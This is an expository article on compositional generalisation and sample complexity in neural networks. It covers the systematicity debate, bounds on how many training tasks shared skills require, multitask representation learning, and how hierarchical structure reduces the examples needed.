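# Compositional generalisation in neural networks: reusable skills and sample complexity

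## What a reusable skill is and what sample complexity measures

Compositional generalisation is success at a task that combines parts the learner has seen before in a new way. It matters in machine learning largely because a few operations can be combined in an enormous number of ways, and a learner that needs new training data for each combination cannot get enough data to cover them all.

Here are ten operations on a string of letters: reverse it, sort it alphabetically, remove the vowels, shift every letter one place along the alphabet, double every letter, delete repeated letters, drop the first letter, move the last letter to the front, swap the first and last letters, and keep every second letter. Applying five of them in a row, with repeats allowed, gives $10^5$ = 100,000 possible sequences. One sequence is reverse, remove vowels, shift, sort, double. It turns "planet" into "tenalp",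 then "tnlp", "uomq", "moqu" and finally "mmooqquu". If the shift comes before the vowel removal, the same word becomes "bbffmmqq", so the result depends on the order of the operations as well as on which ones are used.

Each of the ten operations is a skill, meaning a simple operation that appears in many tasks (the literature also uses "primitive", "sub-task" and "atomic function"). Each sequence of five is a composite task. Researchers use similar tasks. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained networks on sequences of two to six string functions, including sorting, shifting and keeping only the vowels. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, used shell pipelines, in which each small command passes its output to the next. In general, N operations available at each of L positions give $N^L$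 composite functions (*Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, 2023). *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) points out that learning each of them from scratch is infeasible, so it is sensible to learn the basic skills and then learn to combine them.

Most of the learners are standard neural networks, which consist of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds them up, and passes on a result. In a multilayer perceptron, the units form layers, each feeding the next. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a running state along. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, lets every position in a sequence draw on information from other positions. None of the three has a part designed for sorting or removing vowels. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly measures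 the network's error on some examples and makes the small change to the weights that would reduce that error fastest. Each change depends only on the error, not on whether the network is learning skills.

A network can solve the training tasks in different ways. It can memorise, storing what it needs for each task separately, or it can generalise, learning something like the ten operations plus a rule for chaining them. Its performance on those tasks is the same either way.

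### Counting tasks and counting examples

Sample complexity is the amount of training data a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy. For a single task, this is the number of pairs of input and correct output the network needs before it gets, say, 95% of new strings right. With 100,000 tasks, "amount" could mean the number of distinct sequences in the training set or the number of example strings for each sequence. Papers often conflate the two.

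*Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses separate symbols for the number of training tasks and the number of demonstrations of each. It also distinguishes handling new inputs to a trained task from handling a task that was absent from training. Pruthi and colleagues' networks scored 90–100% on new strings within the sequences they had trained on, but that score does not measure how they perform on other sequences.

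Training on fewer tasks does not always mean using less data, because the learner may need more examples of each task. Suppose a family has 100,000 tasks, and a learner that treats each one separately needs 1,000 examples per task, or 100 million in total. A second learner shares skills across tasks and masters the family after training on only 200 of them. If it also needs 1,000 examples per task, it uses 200,000 examples, 500 times fewer. If it needs a million per task, it uses 200 million, twice as many as the first learner. Abedsoltan and colleagues' theorem caps the number of training tasks needed at roughly the number of skills, but it does so in the limit where the number of examples per task goes to infinity.

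What an example contains also matters. End-to-end training shows only the input "planet" and the output "mmooqquu". Intermediate supervision also shows the four strings in between. Such an example carries more information, so a count of one kind does not convert into a count of the other. Abedsoltan and colleagues assume that the learner gets the output of every step. The network also needs to know which task to do. The input may list the five operations by name, or it may give a few solved strings as demonstrations and leave the network to work out the sequence. With demonstrations, the number given at test time is a third quantity to report.

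### Four questions inside one claim

The claim that a learner should acquire ten skills once, recombine them, and so need far less data contains four separate questions:

1. Can a standard network represent the shared skills at all, meaning is there any setting of its weights that carries out the ten operations and chains them?
2. Does training find such a setting?
3. Does the trained network reuse its skills, with the same weights doing the sorting wherever sorting occurs?
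4. Does reuse lower the amount of data needed?

A yes to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a yes to the next. Suitable weights may exist that gradient descent never finds. A network may solve all 100,000 tasks without any reuse, by learning a thousand separate copies of sorting, one for each group of similar tasks. A network might also memorise first and develop reusable skills only after it has used the extra training data that reuse was meant to make unnecessary. A part of a network that carries out one skill is called a module, and whether standard networks develop modules is an empirical question.

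A claim that composition reduces the data a network needs also requires a baseline. *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (2024) sets out rival hypotheses for a network that learns a composite task alongside its sub-tasks. One is that the composite task takes fewer examples to learn than all its sub-tasks combined, and a stronger one is that it takes fewer than the hardest sub-task alone. If sorting takes 5,000 examples to learn and each of the other four steps in a sequence takes 1,000, the weaker hypothesis predicts that the sequence takes fewer than 9,000 examples and the stronger one fewer than 5,000. Both are modest compared with the field's hope that a network will need almost no examples to learn its hundredth sequence.

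### The systematicity dispute

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind as a network of simple connected units. They started from the fact that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John" (later writers usually replace the girl with Mary). They called this property systematicity and contrasted it with learning a phrase book, where a tourist can memorise one line and not know the next, whereas native speakers never have gaps of that kind.

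Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation was that sentences, and the thoughts behind them, have parts that keep their meaning when they change places. Anyone who has the parts and the rule for joining them can form both sentences. If each thought were instead an unstructured whole, having one would give no reason to expect the other. They argued that connectionist networks treat thoughts this way, as items on a list. Since any collection of items makes a possible list, such networks would permit what they called punctate minds, which have a few unrelated abilities and arbitrary gaps between them. We find no such minds, so they concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network, except perhaps as the hardware that runs a symbolic system.

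Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) argue in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* that the 1980s dispute was over whether the architecture explains why minds are always systematic, not whether a network could behave systematically. They imagine a language of exactly four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A simple list handles that language perfectly and is probably the most efficient way to store it. However, nothing about a list explains why it should contain all four sentences rather than three. Memorising is easy for four sentences, but the amount to memorise becomes the main problem with 100,000 sequences.

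It is unclear how much symbolic structure guarantees. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts the philosopher Ken Aizawa's objection that a machine can compute over symbols such as John, loves and Mary and still lack any systematic relation between the things it can represent. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that a designer could contrive a symbolic system with gaps, but reply that its definition would be more complicated than that of a systematic one because it must spell out the exceptions. This seems right, and it moves the argument from which systems are possible to which have the shorter description.

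The best-known reply on behalf of networks came from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who accepted that systematicity needs explaining but held that networks have the means to explain it. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) showed how a pattern spread across many units can represent a structure whose parts remain recoverable. Each part, and each role a part can play, is represented by a list of numbers. Multiplying every number in a part's list by every number in a role's list binds the part to the role, and adding up the results for all the pairs represents the whole structure.

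A toy case that leaves out the verb shows the mechanism. John is (1, 2), the girl is (2, −1), the lover role is (1, 1) and the beloved role is (1, −1). Multiplying each of John's numbers by the lover role gives (1, 1, 2, 2). Doing the same for the girl as beloved gives (2, −2, −1, 1), and the sum is (3, −1, 1, 3). With the roles reversed, the sum is (3, 1, 1, −3). The two thoughts produce different patterns on the same four units, and no single unit stands for John. We can find the lover in the first pattern by splitting it into (3, −1) and (1, 3), multiplying each pair by the lover role (1, 1) and adding within the pair. This gives (2, 4), which is twice John's (1, 2). Recovery is exact as long as the structure does not exceed the network's capacity.

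So a network can represent shared parts, at least when someone designs the representation by hand. Smolensky acknowledged that the learning rules of the day did not seem powerful enough for a network to find such representations of language on its own. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued from architecture and Smolensky from representation, and neither side considered the amount of data. This left open whether gradient descent would produce reusable parts and whether those parts would reduce the data needed for learning. Later behavioural tests, such as the 2018 set of miniature commands called SCAN, examined whether networks could handle new combinations.

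In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) judge the gap in compositional behaviour between neural networks and people to be smaller than ever, and give the example of a language model writing a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. They also report that language models train on trillions of words, at least ten thousand times the estimated 10 million to 100 million that a human learner needs. The comparison is loose, because those trillions of words also supply many facts that no child learns, but it shows that a network can be skilled at combining things and still use far more data than a person.

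### Many tasks from a short program

Not every large set of tasks offers something to reuse. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) defines a kind that does, called a compositional task family. Such a family has M modules, each task uses up to K of them, and the number of tasks grows roughly as $M^K$. A fixed rule, the composition operator, takes the chosen modules and returns the task. Different choices of modules must give different tasks, and the length of the shortest computer program that implements the rule must grow more slowly than exponentially as K increases.

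The condition on program length is mainly what separates a compositional family from an arbitrary set of tasks. The text example fits the definition if "sort at step three" and "sort at step four" count as separate modules, which makes fifty modules with five in use at a time. A program for the whole family needs only ten short routines and a loop. Going from five steps to six raises the number of tasks from 100,000 to a million but hardly changes the program. By contrast, the only program for 100,000 arbitrary functions with nothing in common is one that lists them all, and no learner could work out some of them from the others.

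The text example breaks the other condition, though. Reversing a string and then sorting it gives the same result as sorting it twice, so "reverse, sort" and "sort, sort", followed by the same three operations, are the same function. The 100,000 recipes therefore produce fewer than 100,000 distinct functions. Pruthi and colleagues call this composition equivalence, and conclude that a test sequence should count as new only if its overall effect is new, since otherwise the network may already have learned the same function from a different recipe.

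For families that meet both conditions, the memorising solution is much larger than the generalising one. Redhardt and colleagues studied a broad class in which each task is itself a small network, assembled from K of M sets of weights. Memorising every such task takes capacity that grows exponentially, but they proved that an ordinary multilayer perceptron can approximate the whole class, to any chosen precision, with a number of units that grows only in proportion to M. The proof constructs the weights directly, so it does not show that gradient descent would find them.

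Their formal definition of compositional generalisation does involve training. A model generalises over a family if there is a set of training tasks, growing more slowly than exponentially in K, such that any weights that do best on those tasks also do best on the entire family. In the text example, the family grows tenfold with each added step, but the training set must not keep growing by a fixed factor. The definition limits only the number of training tasks. Inputs for each task are drawn from an unlimited supply, so a model could satisfy the definition while using any number of examples per task.

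## How shared skills reduce the number of training tasks

Suppose a learner has trained on a random sample of the 100,000 string tasks and must now handle the rest. Abedsoltan and colleagues proved that about $D\ln(100DT)$ random tasks are enough for a family of this shape, with T steps and D possible skills at each step, so $D^T$ tasks in all. Here ln is the natural logarithm. The string tasks are chains of five operations, each chosen from ten, so T = 5 and D = 10, which gives 86 training tasks.

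### Where the 86 comes from

The proof is a counting argument. A learner that has seen sorting at step three of any training task can copy that step when a new task requires sorting at step three. It is therefore enough for the training tasks together to include every skill at every step, even if two particular skills never occur in the same task. That makes DT pairs of skill and step, or 50 in the string example.

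Take one of those pairs, sorting at step three. A random task contains it with probability 1/D, here one in ten. The chance that n independent random tasks all lack it is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{D}\right)^n \le e^{-n/D}.$$

The chance that at least one of the $DT$ pairs is missing is at most the sum of their separate chances, which is at most $DT\,e^{-n/D}$. Setting this bound to 1/100 and solving for $n$ gives $n = D\ln(100DT)$. In the example, that is 10 × ln 5,000 ≈ 85.2, so 86 tasks leave less than a 1% chance that any pair is missing.

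The number of steps appears inside the logarithm, so longer chains require few extra training tasks. With ten steps instead of five, the family has ten billion tasks, and the formula gives 93 training tasks. Adding skills raises the requirement more, since twenty skills in chains of five make 3.2 million tasks and need 185 for training.

Most of the benefit comes from the early tasks. A new task is solvable if all five of its pairs have appeared in training, which has probability $(1-0.9^n)^5$ after $n$ random tasks. This probability is 52% after 20 tasks and 93% after 40. The remaining 46 tasks cover the last few pairs, which matter because each missing pair makes a tenth of the family unsolvable.

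Ten tasks are enough if they are chosen deliberately. The first task uses skills 1 to 5 in order, the second uses skills 2 to 6, and so on, wrapping round from skill 10 to skill 1. Every skill then appears exactly once at every step. Fewer than ten would not be enough, since each task uses only one skill per step. Choosing tasks at random therefore takes eight or nine times as many here.

The count also treats sorting at step three and sorting at step four as separate skills. A learner that recognised them as the same skill would need to see each operation only once, at any step. Each five-step task gives it five chances to see an operation, so the same calculation yields 14 tasks instead of 86. The theorem doesn't depend on whether real networks carry a skill from one step to another.

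### Recognising a new task

The 86 training tasks supply the parts, but the learner still has to identify which parts a new task uses. In the theorem, it does this from demonstrations, each showing an input and the correct output of every step. For each step, the learner can compare how all 86 training tasks performed it and keep the version that makes the demonstrated outputs most probable.

How many demonstrations this takes depends on how different the skills are. The theorem has a separation constant c for this, a lower bound on the distance between any two skills at the same step. For skills that always give the same output for the same input, c is the share of inputs on which two skills disagree. By a standard inequality, a wrong candidate looks at least as good as the right one after ℓ demonstrations with probability at most $e^{-c^2\ell/2}$. With n candidates at each of T steps, the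 chance of any such mix-up stays under 1% if

$$\ell \ge \frac{2\ln(100\,T\,n)}{c^2}.$$

With c = 0.5, T = 5 and n = 86, this is 8 × ln 43,000 = 85.4, so 86 demonstrations are enough. This number matches the number of training tasks by coincidence. Together, the two bounds limit the chance of failure to at most 2%. If the closest skills disagreed on only a tenth of inputs, more than 2,100 demonstrations would be required.

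The string operations need far fewer than 86 demonstrations. That bound also covers skills with random outputs, where one unexpected output is only weak evidence against a candidate. Sorting and reversing are deterministic, so one mismatch rules a candidate out. If each wrong skill produces the wrong output on half of all inputs, 13 demonstrations are enough to eliminate all nine wrong skills at all five steps with 99% confidence.

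### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem shows that some learner can do this under favourable conditions, but that learner need not be a transformer trained by gradient descent.

The theorem's learner knows from the start where one step stops and the next begins, so it receives "planet" to "mmooqquu" as five small problems. Real language models often lack this knowledge. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* tested twelve open models on nine composite word tasks, such as replacing two words with their opposites and also swapping them. The prompts mixed examples of each simple task with a few examples of the composite one. Extra examples of the simple tasks made the models worse at the composite task. Raising their number from 2 to 30 per simple task lowered the average accuracy of Llama-13B, an early open model, by 7.5%. The models often erred by carrying out only one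 operation, and were more likely to do this when the prompt held more examples of that operation. Accuracy improved when the researchers rewrote each simple example as a composite example with its missing steps marked. These models are old, and they had to pick up the skills from a prompt instead of from training, so the 7.5% drop is weak evidence about current systems. The results do suggest that matching an example to its step is difficult, and the theorem's learner never has to do it.

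The skills must also be distinguishable, and the string operations are not always. Once a string has been sorted and its repeated letters deleted, "sort" and "delete repeated letters" both leave it unchanged, so no number of demonstrations can show which one was used at the next step. Confusing them is harmless in this task because either choice gives the right answer, but it might not be in other cases.

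The assumption that tasks are chosen at random matters more. The calculation gives every skill the same one-in-ten chance at every step. If sorting appeared at step three in only one task in a thousand, the counting argument would require about 1,000 × ln 5,000, or 8,500 tasks. Undesigned data, such as text from the web, is likely to contain such rare pairs of skill and step. Dependence between steps is less of a problem. If sorting tended to follow reversing, the sum over pairs would still be valid, provided each pair kept a reasonable chance of appearing.

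The theorem allows unlimited examples per training task, so estimating the total number of examples requires an extra assumption. If 1,000 examples are enough to learn one step of one task, then 86 training tasks require 86,000 examples, compared with 100 million for learning every task separately at the same rate. The learner doesn't need to notice that two training tasks share a skill, because it can keep 86 separate versions of each step and choose among them later.

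Even with unlimited examples, the training tasks in the string family may not show a skill on every kind of input. Suppose the only training task with sorting at step three removes the vowels at step two. The learner then never sees a vowel sorted at that step, so it has no examples of where to put an "a". This pair of skill and step counts as covered in the counting argument, but the learner has seen the skill on only some of the inputs it will later meet. Each pair appears in eight or nine of the 86 tasks on average, which makes this gap less likely but doesn't rule it out.

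### The parity experiments

Abedsoltan and colleagues used parity tasks to test whether transformers behave like the theorem's learner. Each task has a few hidden positions in a string of bits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of those positions hold a 1. For example, if the hidden positions in 0110100110 are 2, 5 and 9, all three hold a 1, so the answer is 1. The prompt contains demonstrations for one choice of hidden positions, and the network must answer for a new string.

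Parity fits the theorem because it breaks into steps, each of which picks one more hidden position and updates a running total. In the example, the totals are 1, then 0, then 1. The skills at a step are the positions it could pick. Two different picks lead to different totals exactly when the bits at those positions differ, which happens for half of all random strings. The separation constant is therefore 0.5, the value used in the calculation above.

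The main experiment compared two transformers. One used a chain of thought, so its demonstrations and its own output included the running totals, and the other worked only with final answers. After training on 45 tasks, the transformer with the chain of thought solved parity tasks that were missing from its training, and the other did not. This matches the theory, which requires the output of every step. It is also good evidence that gradient descent can find a solution that recombines skills, at least when the steps are this simple and the training data shows each one. The result doesn't show how many examples such training needs, because 45 is the number of tasks.

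The training set must also contain the right tasks. Abedsoltan and colleagues chose some training sets adversarially, leaving out tasks so as to do the most harm, and the transformers failed even when trained on nearly all the tasks in the family. In the string example, for instance, removing every task that sorts at step three would leave 90,000 of the 100,000 tasks, about a thousand times as many as the 86 random ones. But a learner trained on all of them would never see sorting at step three, so it would have no basis for solving the other 10,000.

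The experiments compared withholding a single bit position from training with withholding a pair of positions. By the counting argument, only withholding a single position should make the learner fail, because a learner that has seen each position separately has every part it needs for a pair it has never seen. As this argument predicts, the transformers handled the missing pair but failed on the missing position. For parity, then, the combinations that training data has to contain are close to what the proof predicts.

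The same researchers found that transformers also generalise this way in arithmetic and language translation. Parity remains the cleanest test because the experimenter knows every skill and can list every task in the family.

### Sharing a representation across tasks

The idea that learning related tasks together can reduce the data needed for each is much older than transformers. In the earlier theory, all the tasks share one first stage, called a representation, instead of each using a selection from a list of skills. The representation turns the raw input into a short list of useful features, and each task adds a small final stage of its own. In handwriting recognition, for example, telling each letter from the others is a separate task, and a first stage that straightens and centres the image of a character helps equally with all of them.

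*Learning Model Bias* (Baxter, 1995) gives a simple formula for the gain from sharing skills. If learning one task from scratch takes about a + b examples, where b is the number needed to learn the part the tasks share, then learning n tasks together takes about a + b/n examples per task. The b examples are spread across the tasks, but each task still needs about a examples of its own.

Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, worked this out for neural networks. Let the shared part have W weights and produce k features, and let each task add k + 1 weights that combine the features into an answer. To keep the true error within ε of the error on the training data, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough for each of the n tasks to have

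$$m = \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\left[\left(k+1+\frac{W}{n}\right)\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right]$$

examples, where C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. Most of this formula is the same however many tasks there are, apart from the small last term. What changes is k + 1 + W/n.

In a network with 100 inputs, 50 hidden units and 10 features, the shared part has 50 × 101 + 10 × 51 = 5,560 weights, and each task adds 11. The table gives the resulting number of examples, leaving out the common factor (about 230 times C when ε is 0.1).

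| Tasks learned together | Examples per task | Total examples | Total if learned separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,571 | 5,571 | 5,571 |
| 10 | 567 | 5,670 | 55,710 |
| 100 | 67 | 6,660 | 557,100 |
| 1,000 | 17 | 16,560 | 5,571,000 |

Learning ten tasks together takes barely more examples in total than learning one. With a thousand tasks, joint learning uses about 340 times fewer examples than learning each task separately. Adding more tasks after that helps little, because the number of examples per task can't fall below 11. Baxter also proved a nearly matching lower bound for networks whose units are either fully on or fully off, so this floor is not an artefact of the proof. For these networks, any algorithm with substantially fewer examples will fail on some set of n tasks.

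Unlike most of what Abedsoltan and colleagues proved, this is a bound on the number of examples, and it applies only to the n tasks in the training set. The theorem guarantees that the features will work on new tasks from the same source only if the number of training tasks is also proportional to W, which means thousands in this example. Baxter could not show that so many are necessary and suspected that they aren't. In one experiment, features trained on 400 Japanese characters were good enough to classify some 2,600 others, although the network had several hundred thousand weights. The theorem's number is far larger than the 86 string tasks because a shared representation can be any setting of thousands of weights, whereas the string tasks only have to cover a finite list of skills, with ten possible at each step.

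The two theories also differ in how much a learner must learn about each new task. A learner with a good representation must still fit 11 weights from the new task's examples. A learner in the string family only has to identify one recipe out of 100,000, which takes about 17 bits of information.

In *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015) compared joint learning with the best that isolated learning can do. In their example, each task classifies points by which side of a plane they lie on. The directions in which the planes tilt are all within the same small set of K dimensions, out of d in the data. Suppose d = 10,000 and each task has 1,000 examples. A lower bound shows that a learner working on one task alone, using any method that doesn't depend on the choice of axes, will misclassify at least 29% of new points with 99% confidence, compared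 with 50% for guessing. If K = 10, a learner that already knew the shared dimensions would have to estimate only ten numbers from the same 1,000 examples.

The difficulty is finding those dimensions. In Maurer and colleagues' bound for new tasks, the error from having to find them shrinks with more training tasks, but not with more examples of each. The bound guarantees that this error is small if the number of tasks is well above K²d, which here is a million. Real problems may need far fewer tasks, but the guarantee is of little use to anyone with a few dozen.

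Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, showed that every example can count if the training tasks are varied enough. Ignoring logarithms, their bound on the extra error for a new task is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{shared}}+n\,C_{\text{task}}}{n\,m}}+\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{task}}}{m_{\text{new}}}}.$$

Here the C's measure how complicated the shared and task-specific parts are, n and m are again the number of training tasks and the examples of each, and $m_{\text{new}}$ is the number of examples of the new task. The product nm under the first root is the total training data, so more examples per task now help. The number ν measures diversity, or how well the training tasks cover the features that new tasks rely on. For logistic regression, a basic method for yes-or-no prediction, with 1,000 inputs and 10 shared features, the second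 root shrinks like $\sqrt{10/m_{\text{new}}}$, compared with $\sqrt{1000/m_{\text{new}}}$ for learning the new task alone. So once the model has learned the shared features, a new task needs about 100 times fewer examples for the same error.

### When sharing does not help

These savings appear only when the tasks have something worth sharing. In Baxter's formula, W = 0 means that the tasks have no common part to learn, so the number of examples per task stays the same however many tasks there are. In the setting of Maurer and colleagues, the advantage shrinks as d approaches K, and joint learning isn't worth the extra computation when the data has about as few dimensions as the shared representation.

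Sharing a representation across unrelated tasks can hurt performance. Baxter proved that the bound on examples per task never gets worse as tasks are added, but that bound limits only the gap between training error and true error, and both can be large. Maurer and colleagues likewise compare a learner with the best available shared representation, which may be poor when the tasks are unrelated.

Suppose 100 tasks each depend on a different input but must share ten linear features. The features can carry ten of the inputs faithfully, which leaves the other 90 tasks without the input they need, or they can carry a lossy mixture of all 100, which makes every task less accurate. More data won't fix either problem, so with enough data, learning each task separately would work better. The remedy is to allow more features, but each one raises k, the part of the sample requirement that can't be divided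 among tasks.

Training tasks can also be too similar to determine the representation, which the learner can only infer from them. If ten features matter in general but every training task ignores the tenth, a representation with the wrong tenth feature fits the training data just as well as the right one. The diversity ν in Tripuraneni and colleagues' bound is then zero, and the bound gives no guarantee. A new task that depends on the tenth feature poses the same problem as a string task that sorts at step three when no training task did.

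## How hierarchical structure reduces the number of examples

In the cases so far, learning took fewer examples because several tasks shared skills. A single task can also be learned from few examples when it breaks into small steps, even if no other task uses those steps. Sample complexity here means the number of examples of that one task.

### The curse of dimensionality

Suppose a function's output changes no faster than its inputs, so that shifting the inputs by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.1. Without further assumptions, a learner needs examples spaced roughly 0.1 apart along each input to predict the output everywhere to within about 0.1. If each input lies between 0 and 1, that takes about 10 examples for one input, 100 for two, and 100 million for eight. Statisticians call this growth the curse of dimensionality, where the dimension is the number of inputs.

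Real tasks have far more than eight inputs. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) give the example of ImageNet, a set of about ten million labelled photographs with an effective dimension of about 50. A function of 50 inputs with no structure would take more than $10^{20}$ examples to learn. Networks still learn to classify these photographs, so the task must have structure that makes it easier.

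### Functions built from small parts

One candidate is hierarchy. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2017), in *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, studied functions that combine their inputs in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on up a tree. With eight inputs, such a function looks like this:

$$f = h_7\big(h_5(h_1(x_1,x_2),\,h_2(x_3,x_4)),\;h_6(h_3(x_5,x_6),\,h_4(x_7,x_8))\big).$$

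Consider a function of eight inputs that is built from seven parts, each with only two inputs. At a spacing of 0.1, a table of values for one part has 100 entries, so seven tables have 700 entries, compared with 100 million for a single table of the whole function.

The same arithmetic applies to networks. Let d be the number of inputs and ε the error we will accept. A shallow network, with one hidden layer of units between input and output, needs about $\varepsilon^{-d}$ parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers) to approximate any function of this smoothness. A deep network whose connections follow the tree needs about $(d-1)\,\varepsilon^{-2}$. *A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025) rounds this to $d\,\varepsilon^{-2}$. With d = 8 and ε = 0.1, the shallow network needs 100 million parameters and the deep one 800,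 ignoring constants. With sixteen inputs, they need $10^{16}$ and 1,600. Both networks need fewer parameters for smoother functions. If the parts have two continuous derivatives instead of one, both exponents halve, and the eight-input figures fall to 10,000 and 80.

The constants matter because an error in a lower part passes through every part above it. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) gives a bound on how these errors build up. If each part can at most double an error in its inputs, three levels of parts, each with error ε, produce a total error of up to 4ε + 2ε + ε = 7ε. To keep the total at 0.1, each part must be accurate to 1/70, which takes 4,900 parameters per part and about 34,000 in all. That is 43 times the simple estimate but still about 3,000 times less than 100 million.

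The seven functions can all be different, because the reduction in examples comes entirely from the small number of inputs that each one has. Poggio and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using convolutional networks, in which each unit takes input from a small patch of the layer below and the same weights normally apply at every position. They trained one five-layer network of this kind and another whose weights could differ between positions. Both did much better than networks whose units took input from the whole image, so most of the benefit came from the small patches. Hierarchy and reuse are therefore separate ways to reduce the number of examples, and evidence that one helps isn't evidence that the other does.

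### When depth matters

A hierarchical form gives no advantage for some functions. Adding eight numbers fits the tree above, with each part adding two numbers, but a single weighted sum computes the total in one step. The same is true of every linear function. Poggio and colleagues conclude that a compositional structure is not enough for depth to help, and identify multiplication as the basic operation for which it does.

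The comparison of 100 million with 800 also has a gap, because the shallow figure is the best possible for the class of all smooth functions of eight inputs, and tree-shaped functions are a small subset of that class. The theorem leaves open whether a much smaller shallow network could approximate that subset. Danhofer and colleagues' informal version of the theorem glosses over this. Poggio and colleagues were more careful, and acknowledged that for one of their examples no proof ruled out a good shallow approximation.

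For particular functions, deeper networks have been proved to need far fewer units than shallower ones, a result called depth separation. Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir found functions that a network with two hidden layers represents with a moderate number of units, while a network with one hidden layer needs a number that grows exponentially with the dimension. Matus Telgarsky's examples need only one input and are built by repeated folding. He starts with a function that rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of its input range and falls back to 0 over the second half. Feeding its output back into the same function gives two peaks, then four, and ten applications give 512 peaks made of 1,024 straight pieces. Each application takes two ReLU units, the most common kind, which output their weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise, so the deep network needs 20 units. A network with one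 hidden layer needs at least 1,023, because the function has 1,023 bends and each unit adds at most one.

### From parameters to examples

A small network usually needs fewer examples than a large one, because it has fewer parameters to estimate from the data. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, made this precise. The learner sees n inputs with noisy outputs and tries to recover the underlying function. For a function of d inputs with smoothness β, the classical result is that the squared error of the best method shrinks like $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$. Smoothness 1 means that the output changes no faster than the input. Smoothness 1/2 permits sharper changes, like those of a square root near zero, where an input change of 0.01 can change the output by 0.1.

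Suppose instead that the function is a chain of stages, and that each part in stage i has $t_i$ inputs and smoothness $\beta_i$. Schmidt-Hieber proved that a suitable deep network reaches, up to logarithmic factors, the rate

$$\max_i\; n^{-2\beta_i^*/(2\beta_i^*+t_i)}.$$

Here $\beta_i^*$ is the smoothness of stage i multiplied by the smoothness of every later stage, with any later value above 1 counted as 1. The maximum is the slowest rate among the stages, so the hardest stage determines the overall rate, and the exponent does not depend on the total number of inputs. Schmidt-Hieber also proved a matching lower bound under mild conditions on the stages, so no method can achieve a faster worst-case rate over the class.

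The table applies the formula to functions of eight inputs with a target squared error of 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.1. All parts have smoothness 1 unless the table gives another value.

| Structure of the function | What sets the rate | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | One part with eight inputs | 10 billion |
| Tree of pairs | Parts with two inputs | 10,000 |
| Four pairs, then one part that joins all four results | The part with four inputs | 1 million |
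| Tree of pairs, then a final step with smoothness 1/2 | The pairs, now with effective smoothness 1/2 | 1 million |
| Sum of eight functions of one input each | Parts with one input | 1,000 |

In the fourth row, the final step has only one input and is easy to learn on its own, but it magnifies small errors in the earlier steps. These counts leave out constants and a factor of $(\log n)^3$, which is several hundred at 10,000 examples. Schmidt-Hieber thinks this factor is probably an artefact of the proof. Either way, the table indicates how requirements grow but is a poor guide to how much data to collect.

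The learning method must also be able to exploit the structure. Schmidt-Hieber compared networks with wavelet estimators, a standard statistical technique that builds a function out of small localised waves. On functions that add up all d inputs and then apply one unknown curve to the sum, networks achieve the one-input rate, while wavelet estimators can do no better than the d-input rate. With eight inputs and smoothness 1, these rates correspond to 1,000 examples for networks and 10 billion for wavelet estimators.

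The theorem requires the network to be sparse, with fewer active weights than there are examples. It also requires training to come close to the lowest training error that any network of that shape could reach. Any excess above that minimum adds directly to the error on new data. Schmidt-Hieber left open whether gradient descent comes close enough.

### Networks with more parameters than examples

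Modern networks don't meet the first condition. Schmidt-Hieber gives the example of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, which had 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million images. Such a network has enough parameters to memorise the whole training set, so the number of parameters can't be what limits it.

Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, measure a network's complexity by the size of its parameters instead of their number. For each layer, they take the square root of the sum of the squared weights, with a small adjustment, and multiply the results across layers to get a number K. The network can have any width as long as K stays below a limit. Raising the limit lets the network approximate the target more closely, with an error that falls as a power of K. It also lets the network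 fit more chance patterns in the sample, which adds an error that grows like $K/\sqrt{n}$, where n is the number of examples. Setting the two errors equal gives the best limit for a given n and a guarantee for the error on new data.

The guarantee depends on the number of inputs to each part, as in Schmidt-Hieber's theorem, so hierarchy still helps when parameters outnumber examples. But the bound is numerically very weak. For the eight-input tree with parts of smoothness 1, it shrinks like $n^{-1/20}$, so reaching 0.01 takes $10^{40}$ examples, ignoring constants. Treating the same function as a single part with eight inputs raises that to $10^{78}$. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their rates are slower than the classical ones and that nobody knows whether they are the best possible for networks of this kind. The bound is useful mainly because it shows that the argument doesn't depend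 on having a small network.

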